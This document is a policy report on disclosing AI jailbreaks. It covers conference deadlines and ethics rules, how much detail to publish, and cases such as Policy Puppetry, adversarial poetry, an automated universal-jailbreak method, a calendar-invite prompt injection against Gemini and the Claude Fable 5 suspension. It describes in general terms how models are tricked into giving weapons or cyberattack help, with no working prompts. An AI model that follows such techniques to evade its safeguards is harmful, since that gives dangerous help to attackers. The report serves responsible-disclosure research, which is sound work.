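A researcher who wants to present a jailbreak at a conference has to plan around dates the organisers set months earlier. Many conferences also have rules about warning developers. If a company has no clear procedure for jailbreak reports, the conference's rules may be the only written ones the researcher has to follow.

### From proposal to talk

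Black Hat runs conferences for security professionals in the US, Europe and Asia. For its London event in 2026, it took proposals from 3 June to 22 July, promised decisions by 25 September and scheduled the talks for 9 and 10 December. Speakers therefore had to apply at least 140 days before the first talks.

Anyone proposing to disclose a new vulnerability at Black Hat must first describe it to the review board, including technical details and the systems affected. The form also has questions about whether the speaker has already disclosed it and, if so, which vendors they told, when, and whether a patch is available. Black Hat writes on the form that it "strongly supports coordinated disclosure", but the form doesn't make notifying vendors a condition of acceptance.

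The public next learns about it from an abstract of 75 to 300 words on the conference website. The abstract must cover the problem, the speaker's approach and the findings, and Black Hat wants the title to show people "exactly what they're getting". If speakers agree to immediate publication, the abstract can appear as early as 1 August, more than four months before the talk. If they decline, Black Hat contacts them before publishing anything. About two months before its larger American event in August 2026, Black Hat announced a programme of more than 100 talks.

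This is awkward for jailbreaks because an abstract has to attract an audience, so it is likely to reveal more than Project Zero's early notices do.

The talk usually reveals the method, perhaps with a demonstration, and a written version may follow almost immediately. For its 2026 event in Singapore, Black Hat planned to post slides and papers by eight o'clock the next morning, but only if the speaker provided them. Other talks have no full written record at first. Microsoft's report on Master Key came a month after the company's talk at Build.

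The form also gives finders a reason to hold back their full report until the talk. Black Hat asks what share of the material is new, because its audiences "expect research they haven't seen before". If a developer blocks a jailbreak in August, publishing the report in September would help other companies check their own models, but it could make a December talk less attractive to the organisers.

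### The talk as a deadline

How much time the developer gets depends on when the finder reports the flaw. Under the London timetable, a finder who told the developer on the last day for proposals would give it 140 days. One who waited for the decision on 25 September would give it 75 days, fewer than the 90 OpenAI had for the training-data flaw in 2023.

A developer that needs more time than the conference date allows can only ask the speaker to leave out details or withdraw, and the speaker may have spent months preparing. The fixed date makes a report harder to ignore, but it also encourages the developer to block whatever the speaker plans to demonstrate and leave the underlying weakness for later. A fix that arrives a week before the talk also leaves the speaker little time to test it or rewrite the slides.

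Google had more time to respond to a prompt injection presented at Black Hat in August 2025. Researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations, and Google's Gemini assistant followed them when the user asked about upcoming appointments. The researchers told Google in February, about six months before the talk, and Google added defences in the meantime. The case is only loosely comparable to a jailbreak, because the victims were Google's own users, which gave the company a stronger reason to act than if a user had persuaded Gemini to break its rules.

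Conference schedules may also become too slow for disclosing jailbreaks. Project Zero will apply a 60-day limit from February 2027. If people who find jailbreaks adopted the same limit, they would have to publish before their Black Hat talks, even if they waited for the conference's decision before telling the developer.

### Security conferences with a duty to disclose

Academic security conferences have stricter rules. Two of the leading ones, the USENIX Security Symposium and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, publish peer-reviewed papers.

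USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) tells researchers to disclose vulnerabilities "as soon as they are discovered" unless they have strong reasons to wait. Reviewers may reject a paper if its authors told nobody about the vulnerability before submitting and can't show that the delay was in the public's interest. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened as a result. For flaws that affect many organisations, USENIX suggests going through a coordinator such as CISA. This approach would suit a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

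Part of the reasoning is that an attacker may find the same flaw while its discoverer keeps quiet. That risk is a reason to tell the developer early, but it doesn't justify delaying publication.

IEEE, the engineering association behind the other symposium, set a later disclosure deadline for 2026. It strongly recommended disclosure before submission but required it only "no later than the rebuttal deadline", the date by which authors must answer reviewers' criticisms. In the second round, papers were due on 13 November 2025 and rebuttals on 17 February 2026. A developer could therefore learn about a flaw as late as 96 days after the submission deadline.

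The symposium opened on 18 May, 90 days after the rebuttals were due. But the conference put accepted papers online as soon as it had the final versions, which were due by 17 April. A developer notified on the last permitted day, the rebuttal deadline, might have had only 59 days before the paper appeared instead of 90, or fewer if the authors finished early.

The IEEE rule also misses papers rejected in the first round of reviewing, because they never reach the rebuttal stage. Researchers whose papers were rejected in January 2026 never reached the deadline, so the conference had no further control over when they told the developer. USENIX's rule covers this case better because it applies from the moment of discovery.

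USENIX gives authors more control over when the paper appears. It normally put papers from its first round online after the final versions arrived in January 2026, but authors could ask for an embargo until the symposium opened on 12 August, which could give a developer almost seven more months. The embargo covers only the conference's copy, though. Both conferences let authors give talks about a paper and post it online as a preprint while it is under review. IEEE asks them not to advertise their results widely, while USENIX explicitly allows disclosure to the public.

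An author might argue that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, as DeepSeek did to CERT/CC, and that these rules therefore don't apply. That argument would be difficult to make at USENIX, whose call for papers lists jailbreaks among the attacks of interest. IEEE's rule covers "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which leaves more room for the argument.

Reviewers can reject a paper that reports no disclosure, but they can't easily verify authors' claims about disclosure. Submissions are anonymous, and IEEE asks authors to leave out full CVE numbers because these could identify them. Reviewers therefore mostly have to take the authors' word that an email reached the right team at OpenAI or Google.

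IEEE kept its deadline for 2027. USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix for 2027, though it strongly encourages one. Its preliminary call refers authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples and resources but does not repeat the demand for disclosure before submission. Reviewers can still reject papers on ethical grounds, but it is unclear how binding the old disclosure rule is.

### Machine-learning conferences leave more to the authors

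Many jailbreak papers go to machine-learning conferences instead, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook has one sentence on disclosure: authors who expose a security vulnerability "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". The conference's code of ethics contains the same sentence, and neither document sets a deadline.

This rule depends on the developer's own procedure. If a company's security programme excludes jailbreaks, the author may have no procedure to follow. If its policy forbids publication without consent, the rule, read literally, would let the company decide whether a paper about its product is published. In *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2026) sorted the contents of AI companies' bug bounty and disclosure policies into categories such as ineligible vulnerabilities,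 prohibited actions, disclosure guidelines and safe harbour. A NeurIPS author with a jailbreak that works on six companies' models may have to comply with six policies, which may differ on when to publish.

ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code but leaves out the sentence about disclosure and refers readers to the original for a fuller discussion. The section on privacy and security gives the example of personal data. ICML requires a statement on a paper's wider impact but supplies a stock sentence for work that raises no unusual concerns. A jailbreak paper would probably need more than the stock sentence, and a reviewer could flag a paper that used it.

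ICLR similarly invites authors to write an optional ethics statement for 2027, with security among the suggested topics, and encourages reviewers to report possible violations of its code of ethics. Under its 2026 rules, ICLR could reject work that broke the code or refuse to let it be presented.

| Conference | Must authors tell the developer? | By when? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hat Europe 2026 | The form asks but sets no requirement | No date | Review board |
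| USENIX Security 2026 | Yes, unless they can justify a delay | On discovery, and before submission | Reviewers and chairs |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2026 | Yes | Rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions | Reviewers, and an ethics committee for flagged papers |
| NeurIPS 2026 | They should follow the owner's procedure | No date | Reviewers, and ethics reviewers mainly for flagged papers |
| ICML 2026 | Its own ethics page has no such rule | No date | Reviewers, and ethics reviewers for flagged papers |

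At NeurIPS, a paper goes to a second round of review for ethics mainly when somebody raises a concern in the first (NeurIPS, 2026). A reviewer who knows machine learning but not security might see a clever attack with good results and never ask whether the developer has heard about it.

In 2026, ICML began publishing the originally submitted version of every accepted paper, including supplementary material, alongside the final one, presumably to make reviewing more transparent. If authors include working prompts in an appendix for reviewers, those prompts will be published with the accepted paper even if the final version omits them. Authors therefore have to decide by the submission deadline what is safe to release. In 2026 that deadline was 28 January, more than five months before the conference.

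### Crescendo reached its conference last

Preprints can make the conference date almost irrelevant to disclosure. Microsoft's researchers presented the Crescendo jailbreak at USENIX Security in August 2025, about sixteen months after posting the paper online. Anyone could already read how it worked, so the talk put no new deadline on OpenAI or Google.

The Singapore team's MasterKey paper also appeared online first, seven months before it was presented at NDSS. This is normal in AI research, because a paper held back a year for a conference could describe an attack on models that nobody uses any more.

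Crescendo's order of publication was better for developers and their customers than an early talk with a later report. Readers had the method and results together, and other teams could test the technique while the affected models were still in service. The conference added outside review and an audience of security researchers, but the review came too late to influence the original disclosure because the preprint was already public. USENIX required authors to consider ethics thoroughly, but not to follow its 2025 ethics guidelines precisely.

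The conference rules therefore mostly influence authors who wait before making a jailbreak public. Someone who posts a jailbreak online on Monday and submits the paper on Tuesday may have trouble with the USENIX reviewers, but the information is already public. The risk of rejection months later is a real deterrent to academics who need publications, but probably not to hobbyists.

### Is an early talk worthwhile?

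Supporters of early talks can argue that they warn people whom a private report doesn't reach. A bank that has built a chatbot on Claude or Gemini isn't usually included in the embargo, but it can learn from a talk that a new kind of attack exists. Project Zero's early notices work on the same principle, but the benefit is smaller for jailbreaks because it's already widely known that models can be jailbroken. Unless the speaker also explains a defence, the bank can do little beyond making its filters stricter.

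A talk also lets the finder claim priority, which matters when several people may discover the same technique within weeks. But a preprint does this better because it records what the finder knew, while a talk's title and vague abstract show only that the finder had found something.

Pressure on the developer is a better argument for using a conference, especially when the company hasn't answered. David Kuszmar spent weeks trying to interest somebody in his ChatGPT jailbreak, and a place on a conference programme might have got him a reply sooner. But some people find it harder to get a place than others. Black Hat asks for a video of an earlier talk in English, or a short technical walkthrough if there isn't one, and applicants for London weren't due a decision until September. An outsider with an urgent report would do better to go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can set a publication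 date without a conference talk.

The main risk of an early talk is that it gives attackers the idea before developers have a defence. This risk is highest for simple jailbreaks such as Skeleton Key, though other people are also most likely to find those anyway.

Early claims are also hard to check. Outsiders don't have the method before the talk, and afterwards the developer may already have blocked it, which is the same difficulty as with Skeleton Key. A finder could avoid this by asking an independent group to reproduce the jailbreak before the developer blocks it and publishing the group's results on the day of the talk.

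## 2025 and early 2026: how much detail to publish

Conference dates and review rules mostly affect when a jailbreak becomes public. Researchers also have to decide how much to say about it. A report can contain almost any combination of the details below.

| Detail | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | A reason to ask the developer about a fix | Little, since people already know that models have such weaknesses |
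| Models affected | Customers and other developers learn that they may have a problem | A list of targets |
| Type of technique | An idea of what a filter should look for | The basic idea, which may be enough if the technique is simple |
| Success rates | A measure of urgency, and a baseline for testing a fix | Help in choosing between methods they already know |
| Mechanism | A chance to fix the cause instead of blocking one wording | A way to invent new versions after the developer blocks the first |
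| Working prompts | An immediate test for any product, and a way to check the claim | A finished attack that needs no skill |
| Harmful outputs | Proof that the model gave real help | The forbidden information itself |
| Automated tool | Repeated tests of every new model | New attacks with little work |

Success rates are usually the detail most worth publishing. A bank with a chatbot can use them to judge how urgent the problem is, and they hardly help anyone who doesn't already have the technique. Microsoft left them out of its Skeleton Key report but included a legible screenshot of the attack, which probably helped attackers more than defenders.

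Harmful outputs are the hardest to justify publishing. If a model has given accurate instructions for a weapon, they stay dangerous after the developer blocks the jailbreak. A specialist may need to read such output to judge whether it gives real help or only sounds plausible, but can do that in private.

The risk of naming the type of technique varies a great deal. The word "poetry" reveals most of the idea behind one jailbreak from 2025. By contrast, someone who learns only that a program can search for jailbreaks automatically still has to write the program.

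### Why the habits of software security may not suit AI

The debate about who gains from publication is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. The company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month.

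Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that both sides borrowed ideas from computer security, and asked whether the comparison was sound. They argue that a publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have obtained it anyway. It therefore gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. The same two conditions apply to defenders, who also need people to work on a solution, a solution that is possible, and an affordable way to put it into use.

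Software flaws do well on these tests because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Locks do badly on them. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He saw no complete remedy short of replacing the whole lock system.

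Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often had more in common with the locks. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion covers only the effect on security.

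### Jailbreaks fall between software and locks

By these tests, a jailbreak of a hosted model resembles a software flaw because the developer can filter it centrally, but it also resembles the lock because the underlying weakness remains. A jailbreak of a downloadable model is closer to the lock. The balance so depends on the model as well as the technique. Publishing a single prompt might help OpenAI test a filter for ChatGPT while giving people a lasting way around the safeguards of one of Meta's Llama models.

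Different details also help different attackers. Working prompts are most useful to people with no skill, whom security specialists call script kiddies, while an explanation of the mechanism mostly helps skilled people who hadn't thought of it. Researchers who explain the technique and withhold only the prompts are therefore mainly protecting against the least capable attackers. These attackers can often find other jailbreaks online and would struggle to follow instructions for a chemical weapon, but they could still do harm with a convincing phishing email. Withholding the prompts therefore has some value, but less than the phrase "too dangerous to release" suggests.

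Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, often made by jailbreak researchers, that publishing is acceptable because another group will soon publish the same thing. Every team could use that excuse, so they want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This weakens part of Zou and colleagues' case for publishing their automated jailbreaks in 2023, which was that similar methods were already in the literature. It doesn't affect the separate argument that attackers would find the technique by themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe do take into account.

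Their rule is demanding for a single team, however. If a rival is going to publish next week, keeping quiet achieves little unless somebody can persuade the rival to wait too.

### An invented example of rediscovery

The value of keeping a jailbreak secret depends partly on how long the secret is likely to last. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance each month that somebody else finds the technique. The chance that nobody finds it in three months is 0.95³, or about 0.86, so a three-month embargo carries about a 14 per cent chance of rediscovery. That chance rises to about 46 per cent over a year and 71 per cent over two years without a fix.

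This assumes that the months are independent, so that if nobody has found the technique yet, the chance that someone will find it in the next month is always 5 per cent. In practice, a hint in a conference talk or better tools for finding jailbreaks would raise that chance. A long period without rediscovery should lower our estimate, because it suggests that the technique is hard to find.

The assumption matters much more for long delays than for short ones. Suppose the monthly chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 9 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, and the three-month figure is still about 14 per cent. But the two-year figure falls from 71 to about 56 per cent, because in half of the cases the technique is obscure.

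The figures also leave out who finds the jailbreak and what they do with it. Another researcher might report it privately, or a criminal might use it alone, whereas publication gives it to everyone at once. A 71 per cent chance of rediscovery therefore doesn't mean that secrecy has lost 71 per cent of its value. The calculation doesn't include what other developers and their customers lose while they wait for the information, either.

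The invented 5 per cent would be hard to replace with a measured figure, because a rediscovery leaves no public trace if the finder keeps it secret. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that some people hoard the jailbreaks they discover so that they can use them before AI companies close the loophole.

The UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) has measured how long it takes to break a model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though the testers eventually broke every system. These are times for finding any working jailbreak, not a particular technique, so they can't be converted into a monthly chance of rediscovery. But they suggest that a single rediscovery rate for all jailbreaks would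 be badly wrong.

### Policy Puppetry: a report with sample prompts

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, published a report in April 2025 on a jailbreak it called Policy Puppetry, which combines role-play with text that imitates a policy. HiddenLayer described the jailbreak as universal, and the company's own summary, *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025), lists affected models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Mistral. According to Futurism, the forbidden subjects included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, mass violence and self-harm.

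HiddenLayer was inconsistent about the technique's name and scope. Sestito called it "Prompt Puppetry" and said it worked on "nearly all" the major models, but Futurism quoted the report as saying "all". The company also described the technique as a prompt injection, although the user is the attacker.

HiddenLayer included sample prompts in its report. One of them made a chatbot give medical advice although its operator had told it never to do so. A company with a similar chatbot could immediately use the prompt to test for the same problem, but anyone who wanted to misuse the chatbot could also use it, with little understanding of why the technique worked.

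Like Microsoft with Skeleton Key, HiddenLayer stood to gain from making the threat look serious. Printing the examples partly addresses the concern that it exaggerated, because readers could test those cases themselves, at least until developers blocked the exact wording.

### Adversarial poetry: detailed figures without the prompts

Seven months later, a team in Italy made nearly the opposite choice. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reported that models often answered a harmful request if the user put it in verse. Most of the team worked at Icaro Lab, a collaboration between the company DexAI and Sapienza University of Rome.

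The researchers first wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a request that a model should refuse. Eight were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six were about cyberattacks, and the rest were about either manipulating people or helping an AI system escape human control. They sent each poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine companies, using the companies' default safety settings.

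On average, 62 per cent of the answers were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to all 20 poems and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to none. The figure was 35 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 10 per cent for GPT-5 and 5 per cent for the smaller GPT-5 mini. Each poem is worth five percentage points, so GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini differ by only one answer.

A low score may not always mean that the safeguards worked. Smaller models often did better than larger ones from the same company, and the researchers suggest that a small model may not understand what the poem is asking for.

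A second experiment tested whether the effect depended on the team's own writing. The researchers had the model DeepSeek R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test into verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8 per cent for the original prose to 43 per cent for the verse. It rose from 10 to 72 per cent for DeepSeek's models but only from 2 to 5 per cent for Anthropic's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

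This second result is better evidence that verse itself makes a difference, because the prose versions provide a comparison. The handwritten poems were more effective, but the paper gives no success rates for the same 20 requests in prose.

Bisconti and colleagues published the type of technique, the models and detailed success rates. They withheld the harmful poems and printed a harmless one about baking to show the form. DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reports that the team was still trying to find out whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor made the technique work, so it couldn't have published the mechanism.

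### The reasons for withholding the poems

The researchers told the press that the poems were too dangerous to share. In WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), they said the method was "probably easier than one might think, which is precisely why we're being cautious". Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* quotes Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, describing it as something "that almost everybody can do".

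These two statements don't fit together very well. If almost anybody can write such a poem, withholding 20 of them gives little protection once the paper's title has revealed the idea. The best defence of the decision is that the team's own poems worked more often than the automatic ones, and that Prandi said some poetic structures were more effective than others. Someone starting from the title would have to find out which, a small but real obstacle that might make them give up.

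Farrant (2025), in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows*, reports that the team contacted all the developers before publication and offered them the full dataset. By 1 December only Anthropic had replied, saying that it was reviewing the study. Withholding prompts from the public while offering them to developers is sensible only if the developers accept the offer.

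Some of the wording was published anyway. By May 2026 the researchers had tricked 31 systems, and The Indian Express printed a line of verse that opened one of the prompts.

### The replication objection

The security specialist Bruce Schneier thought the researchers should release the data they had withheld. He said so in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post of 28 November 2025 on his blog, Schneier on Security. A reader's comment below the post pointed to the writer David Gerard, who had dismissed the paper as marketing. Several of the paper's authors worked for a company that sells AI ethics services, which is a reason to want independent checks.

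The objection has some force here because Bisconti and colleagues contradict themselves. In the text they put the Claude models at 45 to 55 per cent on the handwritten poems, but in the table they give 10, 35 and 45 per cent. In the abstract they report that verse raises the success rate by up to 18 times, but in the introduction they say up to three times. These may just be slips in a paper that had not yet been peer-reviewed, but readers can't check by counting the answers themselves.

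Readers also can't tell how harmful the answers were. The team counted an answer as unsafe if it contained dangerous instructions or if the model merely engaged willingly with a harmful request, so an unknown share of the 62 per cent may have been useless to an attacker. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote. People checked 600 of the answers and largely agreed with the models' ratings, which is reassuring. But all three judges were also among the 25 models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek R1, had written the verse for the second experiment.

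Other researchers can test the general idea with their own poems. Success would support the main claim, but failure would not show whether the original result was wrong or the new poems were worse. They would need the original prompts to check the exact figures.

Publishing the poems would be most useful for checking results on downloadable models such as Llama 4, because anyone could repeat the test on the same copy years later. But the poems would also keep working on those copies, because developers can't patch a model that people have already downloaded.

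This is a good argument for letting a few outsiders see the poems, but a weaker one for posting them online. Schneier's complaint was about public release, which would allow the most checking. But an independent group could answer most of the doubts about the figures by rerunning the poems and reading a sample of the answers, without publishing either.

### A government institute and an automated attack

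How much detail to publish matters more when the technique is a program that produces new jailbreaks. By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington. They did find narrower ones.

In February the UK AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it describes as an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS explains that hosted models had been hard to attack because outsiders couldn't see their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Zou and colleagues had found one way around this in 2023.

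Even this short description is useful to developers, because it shows that a defence can withstand many hours of human testing and still fail against an automated search. Hours of human testing alone are therefore poor evidence of safety. The program itself would be much more useful, because developers could run it against each new filter. It would also be more dangerous than any list of prompts, because it could supply attackers with new prompts after a company had blocked the published ones.

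A government institute has an advantage in handling such a tool because it doesn't need to publish to get a company's attention. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards that summer, along with versions of its models with the guardrails removed and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude at several stages of development, and to the filters it uses against jailbreaks.

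Most independent researchers have no such access. The institute also depends on the companies' goodwill for its access, so it has some reason to avoid embarrassing them, although the February announcement suggests that it was willing to publicise bad news.

### Redaction, vetted access and delay

Researchers have several options between publishing everything and disclosing nothing. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and other groups, sorts these options by what researchers release, to whom and when.

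The simplest approach is to remove the most dangerous parts. The poetry team did this in its paper, and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, did it even in a private report to xAI in October 2025. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions in the screenshots he sent. Redaction works well for harmful outputs, which a reader can't easily reconstruct from the rest of the report, but less well for prompts. Partnership on AI warns that someone may work out the missing part from what the researchers published, and in 2024 Microsoft's team had little trouble reproducing Anthropic's many-shot jailbreak without the code.

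Giving the full material only to vetted researchers answers much of the replication objection, but somebody has to vet them, since anyone can claim to be a researcher. Those turned away may complain of gatekeeping. Choosing who does the vetting raises the same problems of favouritism and shutting out hobbyists as the proposals for protected accounts. An outside body such as a government institute or CERT/CC would be more credible than the original team.

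Researchers can also delay the release until an announced date or a particular event, or set a date on which to reconsider. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

The set period is important because a researcher who promises to wait for a fix may wait forever. In the spring of 2026 the security firm LayerX told Anthropic that a few plain sentences could get Claude to attack a computer network by presenting the attack as an authorised test. The Indian Express reported that the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences.

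A researcher who delays publication can lose credit if somebody else publishes first. Partnership on AI suggests publishing, in the meantime, a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document. Changing even one comma produces a different code, so when the researcher releases the document, anyone can confirm that it matches the earlier code. This would also suit someone who announces a jailbreak but keeps the technique private, as the jailbreaker known as Pliny did in the summer of 2026. A hash of a set of prompts would show that the team hadn't replaced the ones that failed. However, a hash proves only that the text existed, not that the prompts worked.

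## June and July 2026: a jailbreak report and the suspension of a model

Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had withdrawn the model from all users because the US government had learned of a jailbreak and imposed export controls. The earlier jailbreaks Crescendo and Skeleton Key had not led to the withdrawal of a model.

Two separate claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 became known that week. An anonymous researcher called Pliny the Liberator posted his on X. Researchers at Amazon found another jailbreak, and their findings reached the government. The press covered both within days, but Anthropic traces the government's order to Amazon's report alone.

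### A model released with strict filters

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described Fable 5 as more capable than any model the company had made generally available. Anthropic warned that without safeguards people could use the model's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage. Small AI systems called classifiers therefore checked each conversation, and if they detected a risky request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The older model stepped in during fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that some of the requests it took over were harmless.

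Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of companies and organisations that defend computer systems, through Project Glasswing, a programme in which the US government collaborated.

Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The company had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were unavoidable and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

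### Pliny's public claim

Pliny had already jailbroken ChatGPT, Grok and earlier versions of Claude. Less than 48 hours after the release, he announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5, according to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). He said he had combined several techniques, with help from other AI agents, to keep the filters from detecting what he was asking for. He claimed to have obtained material on cyberattacks and chemistry. He later published what he described as the model's system prompt.

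Anthropic disputed the claim. It said the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, and it did not confirm that the system prompt was authentic, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

The switch to Opus 4.8 makes a claim like this harder to judge, because an answer in a Fable 5 conversation may have come from the older model. Pliny said he had also used a modified version of Opus 4.8 in the attack. To assess the examples, a reader would need to know which model wrote each part, and whether Fable 5's contribution was something the filters were meant to stop.

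Infobae, citing a profile in Time magazine, reports that Pliny began publishing his techniques after several companies ignored his private warnings. This is the traditional argument for full disclosure. It is less persuasive in his case now, because he has since worked with OpenAI on its safeguards and could probably have found a contact at Anthropic. It would be more persuasive for someone like David Kuszmar, who couldn't reach anyone at OpenAI in 2024. Pliny also runs an online community of more than 20,000 people who develop jailbreaks together, so anything he posts quickly reaches people who can improve on it.

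### How Amazon's findings reached the government

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to look for security flaws in software by presenting the task as ordinary programming work. Neither of Anthropic's two public accounts gives the date of this discovery. The model had been publicly available for only three days when the government acted, but Amazon was a Glasswing partner and may have had access earlier.

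Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about the findings while the jailbreak was still unpatched. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with identifying Jassy as the source of the warning. It was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or in response to a government request. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026).

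ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* gives the account most favourable to Amazon. It reports that Amazon shared its findings with Anthropic first, and that Jassy raised concerns about advanced models without singling out Anthropic. Sharing the findings with Anthropic first would match the first step of coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's statements are compatible with this account, since the company acknowledged on 12 June that people had disclosed potential jailbreaks to it, all of which it considered harmless or minor. It has not said when Amazon's report arrived.

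Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

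A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government had allowed 90 minutes for the shutdown, which would have run out at 6:51 p.m. But Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 through Anthropic's chatbot at 9:01 p.m., and a script he ran showed that his direct connection to the model failed at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Either Anthropic missed the deadline or the deadline was less strict than the source suggested.

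| Who told whom | Form | Who gives this account |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny told the public | Posts on X, within two days of release | Pliny, as Infobae reported |
| Amazon told Anthropic | Findings, no date given | ITPro, as something "reportedly" true |
| Jassy told Bessent and other officials | Conversations, no date given | Press reports |
| Officials asked Amodei to fix or remove the model | Apparently in calls, no date given | David Sacks, a White House adviser |
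| Lutnick told Amodei to suspend access | Letter, 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic and press reports |
| Officials gave Anthropic their evidence | Spoken only, as of 12 June | Anthropic |

### Did Anthropic have time to respond?

The source who spoke to Fortune said that the government had never mentioned a national security threat to Anthropic before the order. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, gave a different account on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or remove the model, but "Dario refused."

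IBTimes UK also reports that Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. If those calls came before the letter, both versions may be literally true. Officials could have asked for a fix without calling the problem a national security threat, and Amodei could have thought they were having a technical disagreement when the officials thought they were giving a last warning.

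Even by Sacks's account, Anthropic had at most three days between learning of the jailbreak and receiving the order, unless Amazon reported the jailbreak before the launch. By comparison, X had 17 days' notice of CERT/CC's note in 2025.

Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a potential jailbreak. Its statement seems to have changed after publication. In the version that Willison quoted that evening, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed "the report". By 15 June, when IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reprinted the statement, this had become "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique, but apparently it wasn't certain that it had the document the government was relying on, and a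 proof of concept from the government would have settled this.

The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had built a new filter. If Anthropic had worked as fast without that pressure, an ordinary 30-day embargo would have left enough time for a fix without any suspension, but the jailbreak would have stayed usable in the meantime. Whether that was acceptable depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, which was the main point in dispute.

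### The government's grounds

Lutnick wrote in his letter that he feared military intelligence users in Russia, China and other countries could use the models, according to ITWeb Brainstorm (2026). According to SoylentNews' *U.S. Gov't Orders Anthropic to Disable its Newest AI Models Worldwide* (2026), an administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official may have been using "Mythos" loosely to mean both models.

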